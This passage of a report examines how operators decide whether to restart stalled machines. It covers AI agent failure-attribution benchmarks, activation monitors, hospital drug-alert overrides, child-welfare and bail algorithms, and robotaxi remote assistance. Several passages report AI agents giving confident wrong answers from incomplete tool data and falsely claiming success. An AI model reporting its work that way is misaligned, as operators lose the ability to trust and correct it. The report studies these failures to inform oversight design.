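These rates depend on the scoring method. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The test also used exam questions, and a stalled agent's explanations may be more or less accurate. A wrong explanation could still do harm. If an agent halts because of an ambiguous instruction in an email but blames a missing file, the operator will restore the file and press "Continue" without resolving the ambiguity.

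### Finding the step that went wrong

An operator could have another AI model search the log for the mistake instead of trusting the agent's explanation. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built a test for this called Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs by multi-agent systems. The model has to name the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed, and the agent that made it.

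Three experts supplied the correct answers by reading the logs and discussing doubtful cases. They spent 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure, which is longer than most operators could spend on each stall. They were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

Scores have risen since 2025. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked recent models the question directly. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a method that maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, then traces how a suspected error spread. Short runs in the test average 9 steps and long ones average 29.

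| Method | Source | Runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best original results | Zhang and colleagues | Short and long | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, asked directly | Zheng and colleagues | Short | 61.9% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, asked directly | Zheng and colleagues | Long | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | Zheng and colleagues | Short | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | Zheng and colleagues | Long | 82.1% | 35.7% |
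| DeFA, using the model GLM-5.2 | Deng and colleagues | Short and long | 72.3% | 52.7% |

The percentages for long runs appear to come from 28 runs, so a single run changes them by 3.6 points. The best method in the table fails to name the right step in almost half of the cases. Naming the right agent is weak evidence that a model has found the cause. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that an older model, GPT-4o, named the right agent in 59.8% of long runs but the right step in only 6.9%.

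Knowing the approximate location of a mistake could still help someone who will read the log anyway. When Deng and colleagues gave GLM-5.2 the entire log at once, it found the exact step in only 17.9% of runs but came within three steps in 68.5%, close to DeFA's 71.7%. Coming within three steps is less impressive for short runs. In a nine-step log, someone who always guesses the middle step will be that close unless the mistake is in the first or last step.

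High scores can also come from the way people label failures. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents serving simulated airline and shop customers. Always naming the last step as the point of failure, without reading the log, was correct between 67% and 96% of the time. Most of the failures were omissions, in which the agent gave up with the work unfinished, and by convention the labellers marked the point where it gave up as the failure.

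Naagarajan and Streif replayed these runs to look for a database change that had put the correct result out of reach. They found one in only 66 of 596 failed runs. In the other 89%, someone could still have completed the task from where the agent stopped, which is the more useful finding for an operator. It suggests that an operator would do better to check whether the goal is still reachable than to search for a decisive mistake. The researchers could check this by replay because they already knew the correct final state, which an operator usually doesn't.

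### Readings from inside the model

Researchers can also record *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of seven small models to identify the failing step. For one model, Qwen 7B, the classifier identified the right step in 47.6% of short runs, while the model itself named it in 14.3% with the best prompt. They conclude that activations contain information about the failure that is missing from the models' answers.

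The gap may overstate this hidden knowledge because the classifiers, unlike the prompted models, learned from runs with the answers marked. The classifiers might also have learned where in a run the marked step usually falls.

Naagarajan and Streif used activations for a simpler purpose, to flag failed runs. Their monitor compares each run with past successes and gives it an alarm score. A failed run scored higher than a successful one in about 79% of random pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Scoring runs by their number of steps instead achieved 72%, and an AI model that read the log did no better than guessing. For failures in which no tool had reported an error, the activation monitor achieved only 62%.

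Such a monitor could help an operator choose which runs to inspect first. But where failures are rare, most of its alarms would be false, so an alarm would be a poor reason to stop a run.

Reading activations has so far been less useful for explaining behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked AI models to predict whether a particular edit to a prompt would change how another model behaved. An operator asks a similar question when wondering whether removing a file would let a stalled agent continue. Some of the predictors saw only the transcript, and others could also use one of three tools that translate activations into readable descriptions. None of the tools improved the predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. All the predictors were AI models, and people might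 use the tools differently.

Karvonen and colleagues established the true causes by changing the prompt and running the model again. In one case, the model Gemma misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30. A full investigation of one behaviour cost about one to two dollars. An operator with a copy of a stalled agent's environment could test a suspected cause the same way, by removing it and checking whether the agent still halts. As with ReplayRCA, this works only if a computer can restore the environment.

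### Too little, too much or corrupted

A bare "Internal error" gives the worker too little information, and more detail could help. The aquarium logs already contained more than people could use, so adding detail would probably make matters worse. A fault can also corrupt the information, as it did with the Therac-25's dose readings. Changing the amount of detail doesn't help then, because every summary repeats the error.

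Kaynar and colleagues measured how often AI agents pass on corrupted information. In one run, a failing tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of 32,000 dollars instead of the correct 48,750. When a tool returned incomplete data without an error, 38.3% of runs ended in a confident wrong answer, compared with 15.3% after a "permission denied" error. The true rate for incomplete data is probably higher, because the fault left the data unchanged in more than a quarter of the runs where it occurred.

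*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that false claims of success accounted for 75.8% of failures on a set of simulated phone-app tasks, counting only agents that announce when they have finished. These agents did not stall, so an operator who checks the work only when an agent stalls would miss all of these false claims.

Asking for the data again would not have exposed the missing rows, because the faulty tool returned degraded data each time. Kaynar and colleagues instead added a second AI model to supervise the agent and ordinary code to compare the agent's answers with what the tools had returned. This raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut the share of confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8%. An earlier version, which only asked the supervising model whether an answer looked invented, rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones.

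Comparing a number with the tool's output can show that the agent made it up, but this check alone cannot catch the revenue error, because 32,000 dollars was the sum of the rows the tool returned. Finding the missing rows requires a source that the fault did not affect, such as a separate count of the day's sales. The person who ordered food had such a source in the browser's cart but relied on the log.

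None of these experiments asked a person to decide whether a stalled machine should continue, so there is no direct evidence yet that any display improves that decision. An explicit error signal has the best support, because it made AI agents much more likely to notice a fault and report it honestly. The case for letting operators check the result, such as the cart or the shelf, rests on individual examples and the general argument for independent evidence. The checklist with green ticks mainly made people faster and more confident, but did not reduce the number of wrong answers they accepted. Designers should be wary of adding one to a "Continue" button unless its ticks come from something other than the machine's own log.

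## Trials and records of routine overrides in hospitals, courts and shops

In many hospitals, clinicians order drugs through software that checks each order against the patient's record. If the software finds a possible danger, such as an allergy or two drugs that interact badly, it halts the order and shows an alert. The clinician can then change the order or override the alert, a choice hospital staff face many times a day. The halted order is a stall, and overriding the alert is a forced continuation.

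These alerts usually name the danger, so a clinician starts with more information than a worker looking at "Internal error". The clinician is still uncertain whether the danger applies to this patient. Hospital records also cover the many overrides that did no harm.

### An alert that was hard to override

*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial that the two began with colleagues at two Philadelphia hospitals in 2006. They tested an alert that took some effort to override. It concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists already phoned clinicians who ordered the two drugs together, but some clinicians still prescribed them.

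The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians, nearly all of them doctors in training, to the new alert or the usual phone call. The alert blocked the order and displayed a message that the combination was prohibited unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. Penn Medicine calls this a "nearly hard stop" because clinicians could override it only by a deliberately inconvenient method. They could phone the pharmacy, or enter in the alert window that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. They gave that reason for only seven alerts.

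The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians did not reorder after 111 of the 194 alerts (57.2%). In the control group, 148 orders would have triggered the alert, and clinicians did not reorder after only 20 of them (13.5%). Strom and Schinnar describe the group with the alert as 88% less likely to reorder, but 88% is the reduction in the odds. Clinicians reordered in 42.8% of cases with the alert and 86.5% without it, a reduction of about half.

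Clinicians with the alert reordered 83 times. At the control group's rate, they would have reordered about 168 times, so the alert seems to have prevented about 85 reorders, though not all of these would have been mistakes. Penn Medicine reported after the trial that some 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. The trial counted orders rather than bleeding, so it cannot show how many injuries the alert prevented.

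Four patients in the alert group did not get a drug when they needed it. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. The other two waited one day and three days for warfarin. Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. Even so, the university's ethics board judged the delays serious enough to end the trial after about six months instead of the planned seven. The board had at first questioned whether the trial was ethical, because it was sure the alert would work and did not want to withhold it from the control group.

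Preventing 85 reorders while causing four delays means about 21 reorders prevented per delay. If a bleed and a delay were equally harmful, the alert would be worthwhile only if more than about one in 21 of the prevented reorders would have led to a bleed. The threshold per patient would be higher, because the 194 alerts concerned only 52 patients. The comparison may also be unfair to the alert, because the investigators looked for delays that the alert had caused and would not have counted one caused by a pharmacist's phone call. Strom and Schinnar accept that the trial did not settle whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

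The alert worked best in its first three months. Its effect then declined steadily, though the two groups still differed at the end. Habituation may be part of the reason, but the 55 clinicians who triggered the alert saw it an average of only about 3.5 times each. The clinicians may also have learned how to get their orders through.

Strom later advised hospitals to use such blocks very sparingly, according to HCPLive, and gave the example of prescribing isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman. A block in that case is nearly always justified, so it delays few treatments that should have gone ahead. Combining warfarin with the antibiotic is a harder case because some patients need both.

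### Override rates and override quality

Most hospital alerts are much easier to override, and clinicians override most of them. A team led by Karen Nanji examined three years of alerts at a 793-bed hospital. According to Becker's Hospital Review, doctors overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. About 60% of overrides were appropriate, but the share varied widely by type of alert. For alerts suggesting a different drug, only 2.2% of overrides were appropriate when the reason was the patient's kidney function, and 26.4% when it was the patient's age.

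A high override rate does not by itself show bad judgement. In the warehouse example with *L* at 50*W*, a worker who forced the 91% of stops that looked safe lost 0.56*W* per stop on average. A worker who forced a random 91% would lose about 2.2*W*, four times as much. The two workers would look the same in a log that recorded only how often each pressed "Continue".

Between July 2016 and April 2017, staff in six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston overrode 88.5% of 24,231 drug alerts. Two clinical pharmacists independently compared 2,448 of the overrides with written criteria and judged 81.6% appropriate. Staff overrode only about 2% of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients, but the pharmacists found that 18 of the 21 such overrides they reviewed were inappropriate. That sample is small, but overrides are more likely to be mistakes when an alert is usually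 right and staff usually obey it.

Kidney alerts had the opposite pattern. Staff overrode 97.1% of them, and many of these overrides were appropriate. The hospital had recently switched from its own software, whose alerts it had tailored over the years, to a commercial system that produced about five times as many alerts. The new system added kidney warnings about electrolytes, such as potassium, that the researchers considered clinically insignificant. Whether overriding a kidney alert is appropriate can therefore depend on which set of alerts the hospital uses.

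Some alerts were false because the software had wrong information about the patient's treatment. When a doctor replaced one blood thinner with another, the software still treated the first as active and warned against combining them, although the doctor knew the patient would not receive both. The researchers found no injuries after overrides of alerts about blood thinners. The software also warned against paracetamol alone for many patients whose recorded allergy was to a pill that combined it with another drug.

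The researchers also checked for harm in the 1,636 cases where the patient received the drug. They found possible or definite injuries after 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 of every 100 appropriate ones, meaning those that were reasonable given the patient's condition. But the published rates imply that about three quarters of the 56 injuries followed appropriate overrides, because these were far more common.

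The reviewers were uncertain whether the drug had caused most of these injuries. They considered only four definite, and many of the others were abnormal heart readings. In the most serious case, a clinician overrode an alert that a new drug could interact with one the patient took at home. The patient, whose heart rhythm was already abnormal on admission, had a cardiac arrest and died a few days later. The reviewers considered the override only a possible cause of the death.

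The reviewers did not examine the alerts that staff obeyed, so they could not count patients who went without a drug they needed. The Philadelphia trial found such patients because its investigators looked for them every month. A hospital that reviews only its overrides will see the harm from overriding alerts but miss the harm from obeying them, and may conclude that it should make every alert harder to override.

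### Wrong risk scores in child welfare

Clinicians can often see why an alert is wrong, but workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were shown some incorrect risk scores with nothing on the screen to indicate the error. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this accident to study whether people override a machine more often when it is mistaken.

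The workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016, the county introduced a tool that scored each case from 1 to 20, based on records such as earlier contact with child welfare and the criminal courts. If the tool put a child at especially high risk of removal from home, it flagged the case for mandatory investigation. A worker could close a flagged case only with a supervisor's approval, so the flag acted much like the block in the Philadelphia trial.

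For more than a year, the tool received some wrong inputs because a technical fault sometimes made database queries return zero when a family's records contained another value. Most scores were still correct or nearly so, but the tool flagged some cases it should not have and failed to flag others it should have.

Workers overrode the flag in 34% of all flagged cases and in 43% of the wrongly flagged ones. This suggests that they recognised some of the errors, but the difference is small. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova's later analysis, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2022), counted only 41 wrongly flagged cases, so the gap of nine percentage points amounts to about four decisions.

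Fogliato and colleagues also compared wrongly flagged cases with similar unflagged cases. Workers sent the flagged cases for investigation more often, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to help for the family. Neither difference met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. The two analyses are compatible, because workers could have corrected some false flags and still been swayed by others.

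The evidence is stronger for scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of cases whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Of the cases they investigated, more than half of those with too low a score led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. Workers sent cases for investigation about as often when the fault had removed a flag as when the flag appeared.

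But the fault did not affect families at random. A query that wrongly returns zero changes the score only if the family has something on record, so the affected families may have been at higher risk in other ways. A worker could have reacted to an alarming phone call without suspecting that the score was wrong. That would still be a good decision, but it means the study shows that workers compensated for errors, not necessarily that they detected them.

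The workers could compensate because they had all heard or read the allegation in the call and could look up the correct values in the county's records. Many had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access to other information probably contributed to the result, though they could not test it. The tool displayed only a score, and they suggest that showing its inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged workers from checking the original records. The second possibility resembles the problem with a checklist filled in from the agent's own log.

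People can also avoid a machine's errors by ignoring its output. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of meetings about 207 reports in Douglas County, Colorado, where some teams saw a similar score. Workers tended to discount scores that differed from their own view, saying that the tool relied too much on past records and lacked context. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the workers' decision. Workers who respond this way would resist many wrong scores but gain little from correct ones.

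In Allegheny County, the workers used the tool but did not always follow it. After it was introduced, they investigated 77% of the cases whose true scores warranted a flag, up from 65%. Total investigations did not rise, so the scores changed which families the workers investigated.

### Judges and merchants who knew better, or thought they did

Bail judges in a large city on the US east coast were less successful with overrides. They decide whether to release defendants before trial, with the help of an algorithm that predicts who will miss a court date or be arrested again. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured what happened when judges departed from the algorithm's recommendation.

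A judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, even if their judgement is excellent. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge's misconduct rate with the rate the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. They couldn't observe what detained defendants would have done if released, but they could estimate it from differences between judges because the courts assigned cases almost at random.

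On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random.

The better judges had about as much experience as the others and overrode the algorithm about as often for defendants who looked similar in the data, so, as with the hospital alerts, skill could not be judged from the override rate. The difference seems to come from how judges used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and financial resources, while the others gave more to demographic factors such as race. Angelova and colleagues treat this part of their evidence as suggestive.

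The weaker judges were also more easily swayed by recent events. After hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants. The extra detentions did not detectably reduce misconduct. An operator who has just seen one robot injure someone may likewise keep the next robot stopped without good reason.

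*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied a car-parts retailer where merchants could change decisions that software had made from sales data. On average, their changes significantly reduced profitability. The merchants did better than the software for products whose sales were still growing, and worse for mature and declining ones. A growing product has a shorter sales history, so merchants may know things about demand that are not yet in the data. A company-wide rule on overrides would not account for this difference between products.

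### What the better overrides had in common

In the hospital, child-welfare and bail records, the better overrides appear to have used information that the machine lacked or had wrong. The doctor knew that one blood thinner was about to be stopped, and the hotline worker had heard the call. The retail result is consistent with this explanation but does not establish it.

All the judges had access to information about defendants that the algorithm lacked, but most of them still did worse than it did. They gave weight to details that predicted little, such as an address in another state. An operator with extra information also needs to know how much each piece of it should count.

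None of these studies randomly assigned who received the extra information, so they cannot prove that it caused the better decisions. Angelova and colleagues do cite related work by Agarwal and colleagues, in which an algorithm's predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average unless they also received contextual information.

The drug alerts are the closest match to a stalled machine, because software halts an action and a person decides whether it goes ahead. But the clinician chose the action and knows its purpose, whereas an AI agent may have chosen its own next step. A halted drug order also leaves nothing half done, unlike a robot that stops with a container partway onto a shelf.

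A bail judge who rejects an algorithm's recommendation makes the decision directly, which is closer to a takeover than to forced continuation. A worker who presses "Continue" hands control back to the machine that has just stopped, so the outcome depends heavily on its next movement. The finding that 90% of judges did worse than their algorithm therefore can't be used to estimate how many operators would do harm by restarting a robot.

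## Stopped robotaxis and their remote helpers

A driverless taxi stopped in traffic resembles the stalled robot in the aisle more closely than a halted drug order does. The car is partway through a trip, its software hasn't determined how to continue, and a person who may be thousands of miles away can help. The industry calls this *remote assistance*, meaning information or advice that a person gives a driverless vehicle from a distance.

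Much of the public detail about these helpers comes from letters that seven US companies wrote to Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. Interiano (2026) wrote *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* for Aurora, which runs driverless trucks. Markey's office published it with letters from Waymo, Tesla, Zoox, Motional, May Mobility and Nuro. The companies were describing their own systems to a critic, so their statements about what a car will not do are design claims, not test results.

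### From the car's question to its next move

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, had about 3,000 cars in February 2026. Its helpers respond to requests from the cars rather than watching them for trouble. According to Waymo's letter, the car's software sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, even if it could confidently proceed alone. The system passes the request to an available helper certified for that type of question. Questions range from whether the cabin is clean to what path to take around an obstacle.

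The software keeps control of the car and keeps working on the problem while it waits for a helper. Waymo writes that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before a helper answers. When a helper does answer, the reply takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the helper is then available to other cars.

Companies differ in what they show their helpers. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi firm, shows them what the car's software detects, including sounds, and what the car is about to do. A Motional car stops, then sends a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The helper can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area. Motional's helpers can use the outside cameras and sensors but not those in the cabin. Seeing the plan lets a helper know what the car will do if they approve it.

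The helper's reply is one of the inputs to the software that plans the car's movements, which works out the manoeuvre and can delay or reject the suggestion. In one Waymo example, a car held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road was clear, the car reversed to make room, the helper proposed rejoining the road, and the car did so. At May Mobility, a helper can approve a move outside the car's pre-approved driving behaviour, but the onboard system must still validate it.

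According to the companies, an Aurora truck that gets no help should pull safely off the freeway, and a Waymo car that loses its connection should find a place to pull over. A Motional car that nobody can help remotely stays where it is, and the company may send staff to it.

### Advice from Waymo, remote driving at Tesla

Tesla lets its helpers go further. They can change the car's path, move it a short distance forwards or backwards, or reboot its systems. They can also drive it, which Tesla describes as a rare last resort that avoids waiting for a first responder or field worker to move the car. According to Tesla's letter, a helper can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph.

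Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It has built a tool only for cars stopped next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained helper could prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. As of 17 February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

A helper who drives a car remotely takes over control and has to judge the scene continuously from delayed video. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a delay of 300 milliseconds as potentially dangerous for remote driving. A car at 10 mph travels about 1.3 metres in that time. The report compares the companies' delays, using their letters and later correspondence.

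| Company | Where helpers work | One-way delay | Can a helper drive the car? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Median of about 150 ms from the US and 250 ms from abroad | No |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Not given | Yes, up to 10 mph |
| Zoox | Several US centres | 333 ms at worst | No |
| Motional | Las Vegas | 300 ms to the helper, 80 ms back | No |
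| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | 100 to 140 ms, 500 ms at worst | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Aurora | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | Not given | No |

The missing figure for Tesla matters most, because Tesla is the only one of the seven companies whose helpers can drive the car remotely. When helpers only give advice, the differences in the table probably matter less than Markey's office suggests. An extra 100 milliseconds from Manila or Cebu, for example, is small compared with the seconds a person needs to look at a scene and reply. The greater danger is that the scene changes during those seconds, and the car's own sensors then have to detect the change.

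Only Waymo said how many helpers it has on duty. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the number at about 70 worldwide at any time, or one for every 43 cars. About half are in the Philippines. The team that handles collisions and other complex events is entirely in the United States.

### A wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus showing these signals. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

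In *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used video to reconstruct what followed. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a helper in Novi, Michigan, the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car went by, the helper replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended, and a car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

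These findings are preliminary. The NTSB has not said why the helper answered "No", what the screen showed or how long the helper looked at it. Neither a slow connection nor the lack of a US driving licence, both raised by Markey's office as possible causes, seems likely. The helper worked in Michigan, where the typical delay is about 150 milliseconds, and four cars had time to pass between the Waymo car's stop and the reply. One guess is that the other drivers may have made the bus look inactive.

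The "No" was a forced continuation, because it replaced the check that had stopped the car. Markey's office contrasts the case with the companies' assurances that their cars ignore dangerous advice. Those assurances may be true for only some kinds of advice. A car can detect a cyclist in the path a helper proposes, but it has little basis for rejecting a helper's misreading of a signal it was already unsure about. Its sensors could still have detected a child in the road, which is a valuable protection, but stop arms exist so that a child's safety does not depend on a driver reacting in time.

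Holding would also have caused little delay, since the bus would probably have moved on within a minute or two. Because passing the bus could kill a child, the force-or-hold rule favours waiting unless the helper is almost certain that it is safe to pass. A more cautious design could keep the car stopped until the bus leaves or its arms retract, or require a second helper to confirm a "No".

Other Waymo cars had passed school buses for a different reason, with no remote helper involved. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, traces the behaviour to a feature meant to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly classify itself as blocking the bus and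 drive on. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November, eight weeks before the helper's wrong answer in Austin.

### Late answers in San Francisco

Three weeks before the Austin case, Waymo's cars had the opposite problem. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car may first send a helper a request to confirm that it is safe to go, a precaution Waymo introduced when it had fewer cars.

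Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many cars sent confirmation requests at about the same time that a backlog formed, and the late replies added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service and told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in waves.

City officials told a hearing on 2 March 2026 that stopped Waymo cars had delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire, according to the county transport authority, SFCTA. SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that may be too high. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* describes Waymo's figure as nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, and one car can stop several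 times. Waymo's whole fleet then had roughly 3,000 cars across five metropolitan areas.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure". The evidence fits that view, since Waymo had designed the cars to stop and ask for help. Most of the stops were probably unnecessary, because cars crossed thousands of similar junctions safely, but nobody has published a review of the individual stops.

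In the same system, a helper in Austin released a car that should have stayed where it was, and helpers in San Francisco were too slow to release cars that could probably have gone. Sending helpers more questions, or having two people check each answer, would help prevent wrong releases but lengthen the queue. The queue would shorten if the cars sent fewer questions, at the risk of more wrong releases.

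Waymo's main remedy for power cuts partly avoids this trade-off. The company now gives its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This information gives a car stronger grounds for treating a dark signal as a four-way stop, so it needs to request remote help less often. The remedy would not help with a disruption that no data feed reports.

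### When many cars ask at once

A team of remote helpers can be large enough to handle ordinary days for years and still fail within minutes. The following numbers are illustrative and do not describe any company.

Suppose ten helpers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On an ordinary day, requests arrive independently at an average of 5 a minute, so the helpers are busy a quarter of the time. More than 20 requests would arrive in the same minute only about once in 20 years.

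A power cut makes the cars request help at the same time and for the same reason. If they send 30 requests a minute for half an hour and the helpers can handle 20 a minute, the backlog grows by 10 a minute and reaches 300. The last car in the queue then waits 15 minutes. When power returns and requests fall back to 5 a minute, the helpers need another 20 minutes to clear the queue.

Small changes in the work have large effects once the team is at its limit. If crowded junctions are harder to judge and each answer takes 45 seconds instead of 30, the backlog reaches 500 requests and the longest wait rises from 15 minutes to more than 37. At 30 seconds per answer, the team would roughly keep up if it had 16 helpers instead of ten, or if slightly more than a third of the requests never arose.

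Waiting cars can also cause more requests by blocking others. Suppose every 20 waiting cars lead to one extra request a minute. After half an hour, the backlog is more than 650, over twice as large as it would be otherwise. By then, blocked streets alone cause more than 30 new requests a minute, so the queue keeps growing even after the lights come back on, until somebody clears the streets or few cars are left to send requests. Taking cars off the road may then work better than answering faster, which is a good argument for Waymo's decision to suspend its service.

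The order of the queue matters too. If 15 of the 300 waiting cars are blocking emergency vehicles, answering those first takes 45 seconds and delays the other cars by at most that long. But the helpers need to know which 15 they are. In San Francisco, the emergency services knew but struggled to pass the information on. Mary Ellen Carroll, the city's emergency director, testified that her staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo has since told the city that it has created a triage system and given its hotline staff more training.

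A queue may also affect the quality of the answers. Waymo assesses its helpers on correctness and handling time, and withdraws a helper's certification immediately after a mistake. Helpers therefore have reasons to be both quick and careful. Waymo has not published error rates for busy or quiet periods, so it is unknown whether they favor speed or care when 300 cars are waiting.

A commentary published by Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that no remote assistance could have reached the cars if the power cut had also taken down all wireless communications. It calls for emergency plans that cover lost communications and overwhelmed helpers and retrieval crews.

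### When somebody has to move the car by hand

During the San Francisco power cut, people had to retrieve at least 63 Waymo cars in person. First responders moved at least two of them. Waymo's crews presumably moved many of the rest, but the city's summary does not give a breakdown. First responders said they had struggled to move the stalled cars, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

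A single car can cause the same difficulty. During a shooting in Austin in early 2026, a police officer got into a Waymo car and drove it out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that Waymo told Markey only its US-based event response team could move a stopped vehicle. An officer at the scene doesn't need a connection or have to wait in a queue, and can see things the car's cameras may miss, but can't attend to the emergency while moving the car.

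Remote driving of the kind Tesla allows might have helped the police in Austin. It would probably have helped less in San Francisco, because driving a car to the kerb occupies a helper for longer than answering a question.

Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars. At the March hearing, the company and the city agreed that they relied too heavily on first responders to remove disabled vehicles.

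A helper can also move a car safely after a collision. On 23 January 2026 in Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car hit a 9-year-old who had run into the road, and stopped in its lane. The child walked to the kerb with minor injuries. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a helper in Novi called the emergency services and only later gave the car directions to the kerb. Moving a car after a collision can be very dangerous if somebody is underneath it. Regulators revoked the permit of Cruise, a rival robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, according to Cyprus Mail.

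### The figures that companies have not released

Markey asked each company how often its cars used remote assistance and how often a helper's input changed what the car did. All seven declined to say. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and argued that the raw number of requests is a poor indicator of how well its cars drive. May Mobility replied that its rate changes constantly and is not comparable with other companies'.

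Waymo's argument has some merit. A cautious car sends more requests than a reckless one, and many of Waymo's requests lapse before anyone answers. But working out how often helpers are wrong requires the number of requests. If helpers released cars 1,000 times a day, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean one wrong release every ten days, while a rate of 1 in 100 would mean ten a day. The NTSB has described a single wrong answer, which is not enough to tell which rate is closer to the truth.

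It is also unclear how many wrong releases people outside the companies would notice. Buses in Austin carry cameras that record passing cars, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, says these cameras are the main reason the reports came from Austin. A helper who wrongly releases a car at an ordinary junction may leave no such evidence. Needless holds are even harder to count, because a car that waits 30 seconds too long usually breaks no law.

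The companies could probably supply much of this information. Waymo logs every interaction between a helper and a car, and checks samples of its helpers' work. It could report how many stopped cars its helpers released, what share of those releases reviewers judged wrong, and how often a car rejected the advice. The independent firm TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance in 2025, but it assessed training and procedures against an industry guide, which could show whether helpers followed the rules but not how often they were right.

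Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026. This suggests that its cars now handle such obstacles better, but the percentages don't show whether the total number of requests has fallen. Motional also says that remote assistance has never contributed to a crash or near miss involving its cars. Waymo declined to say whether the same is true of its own.

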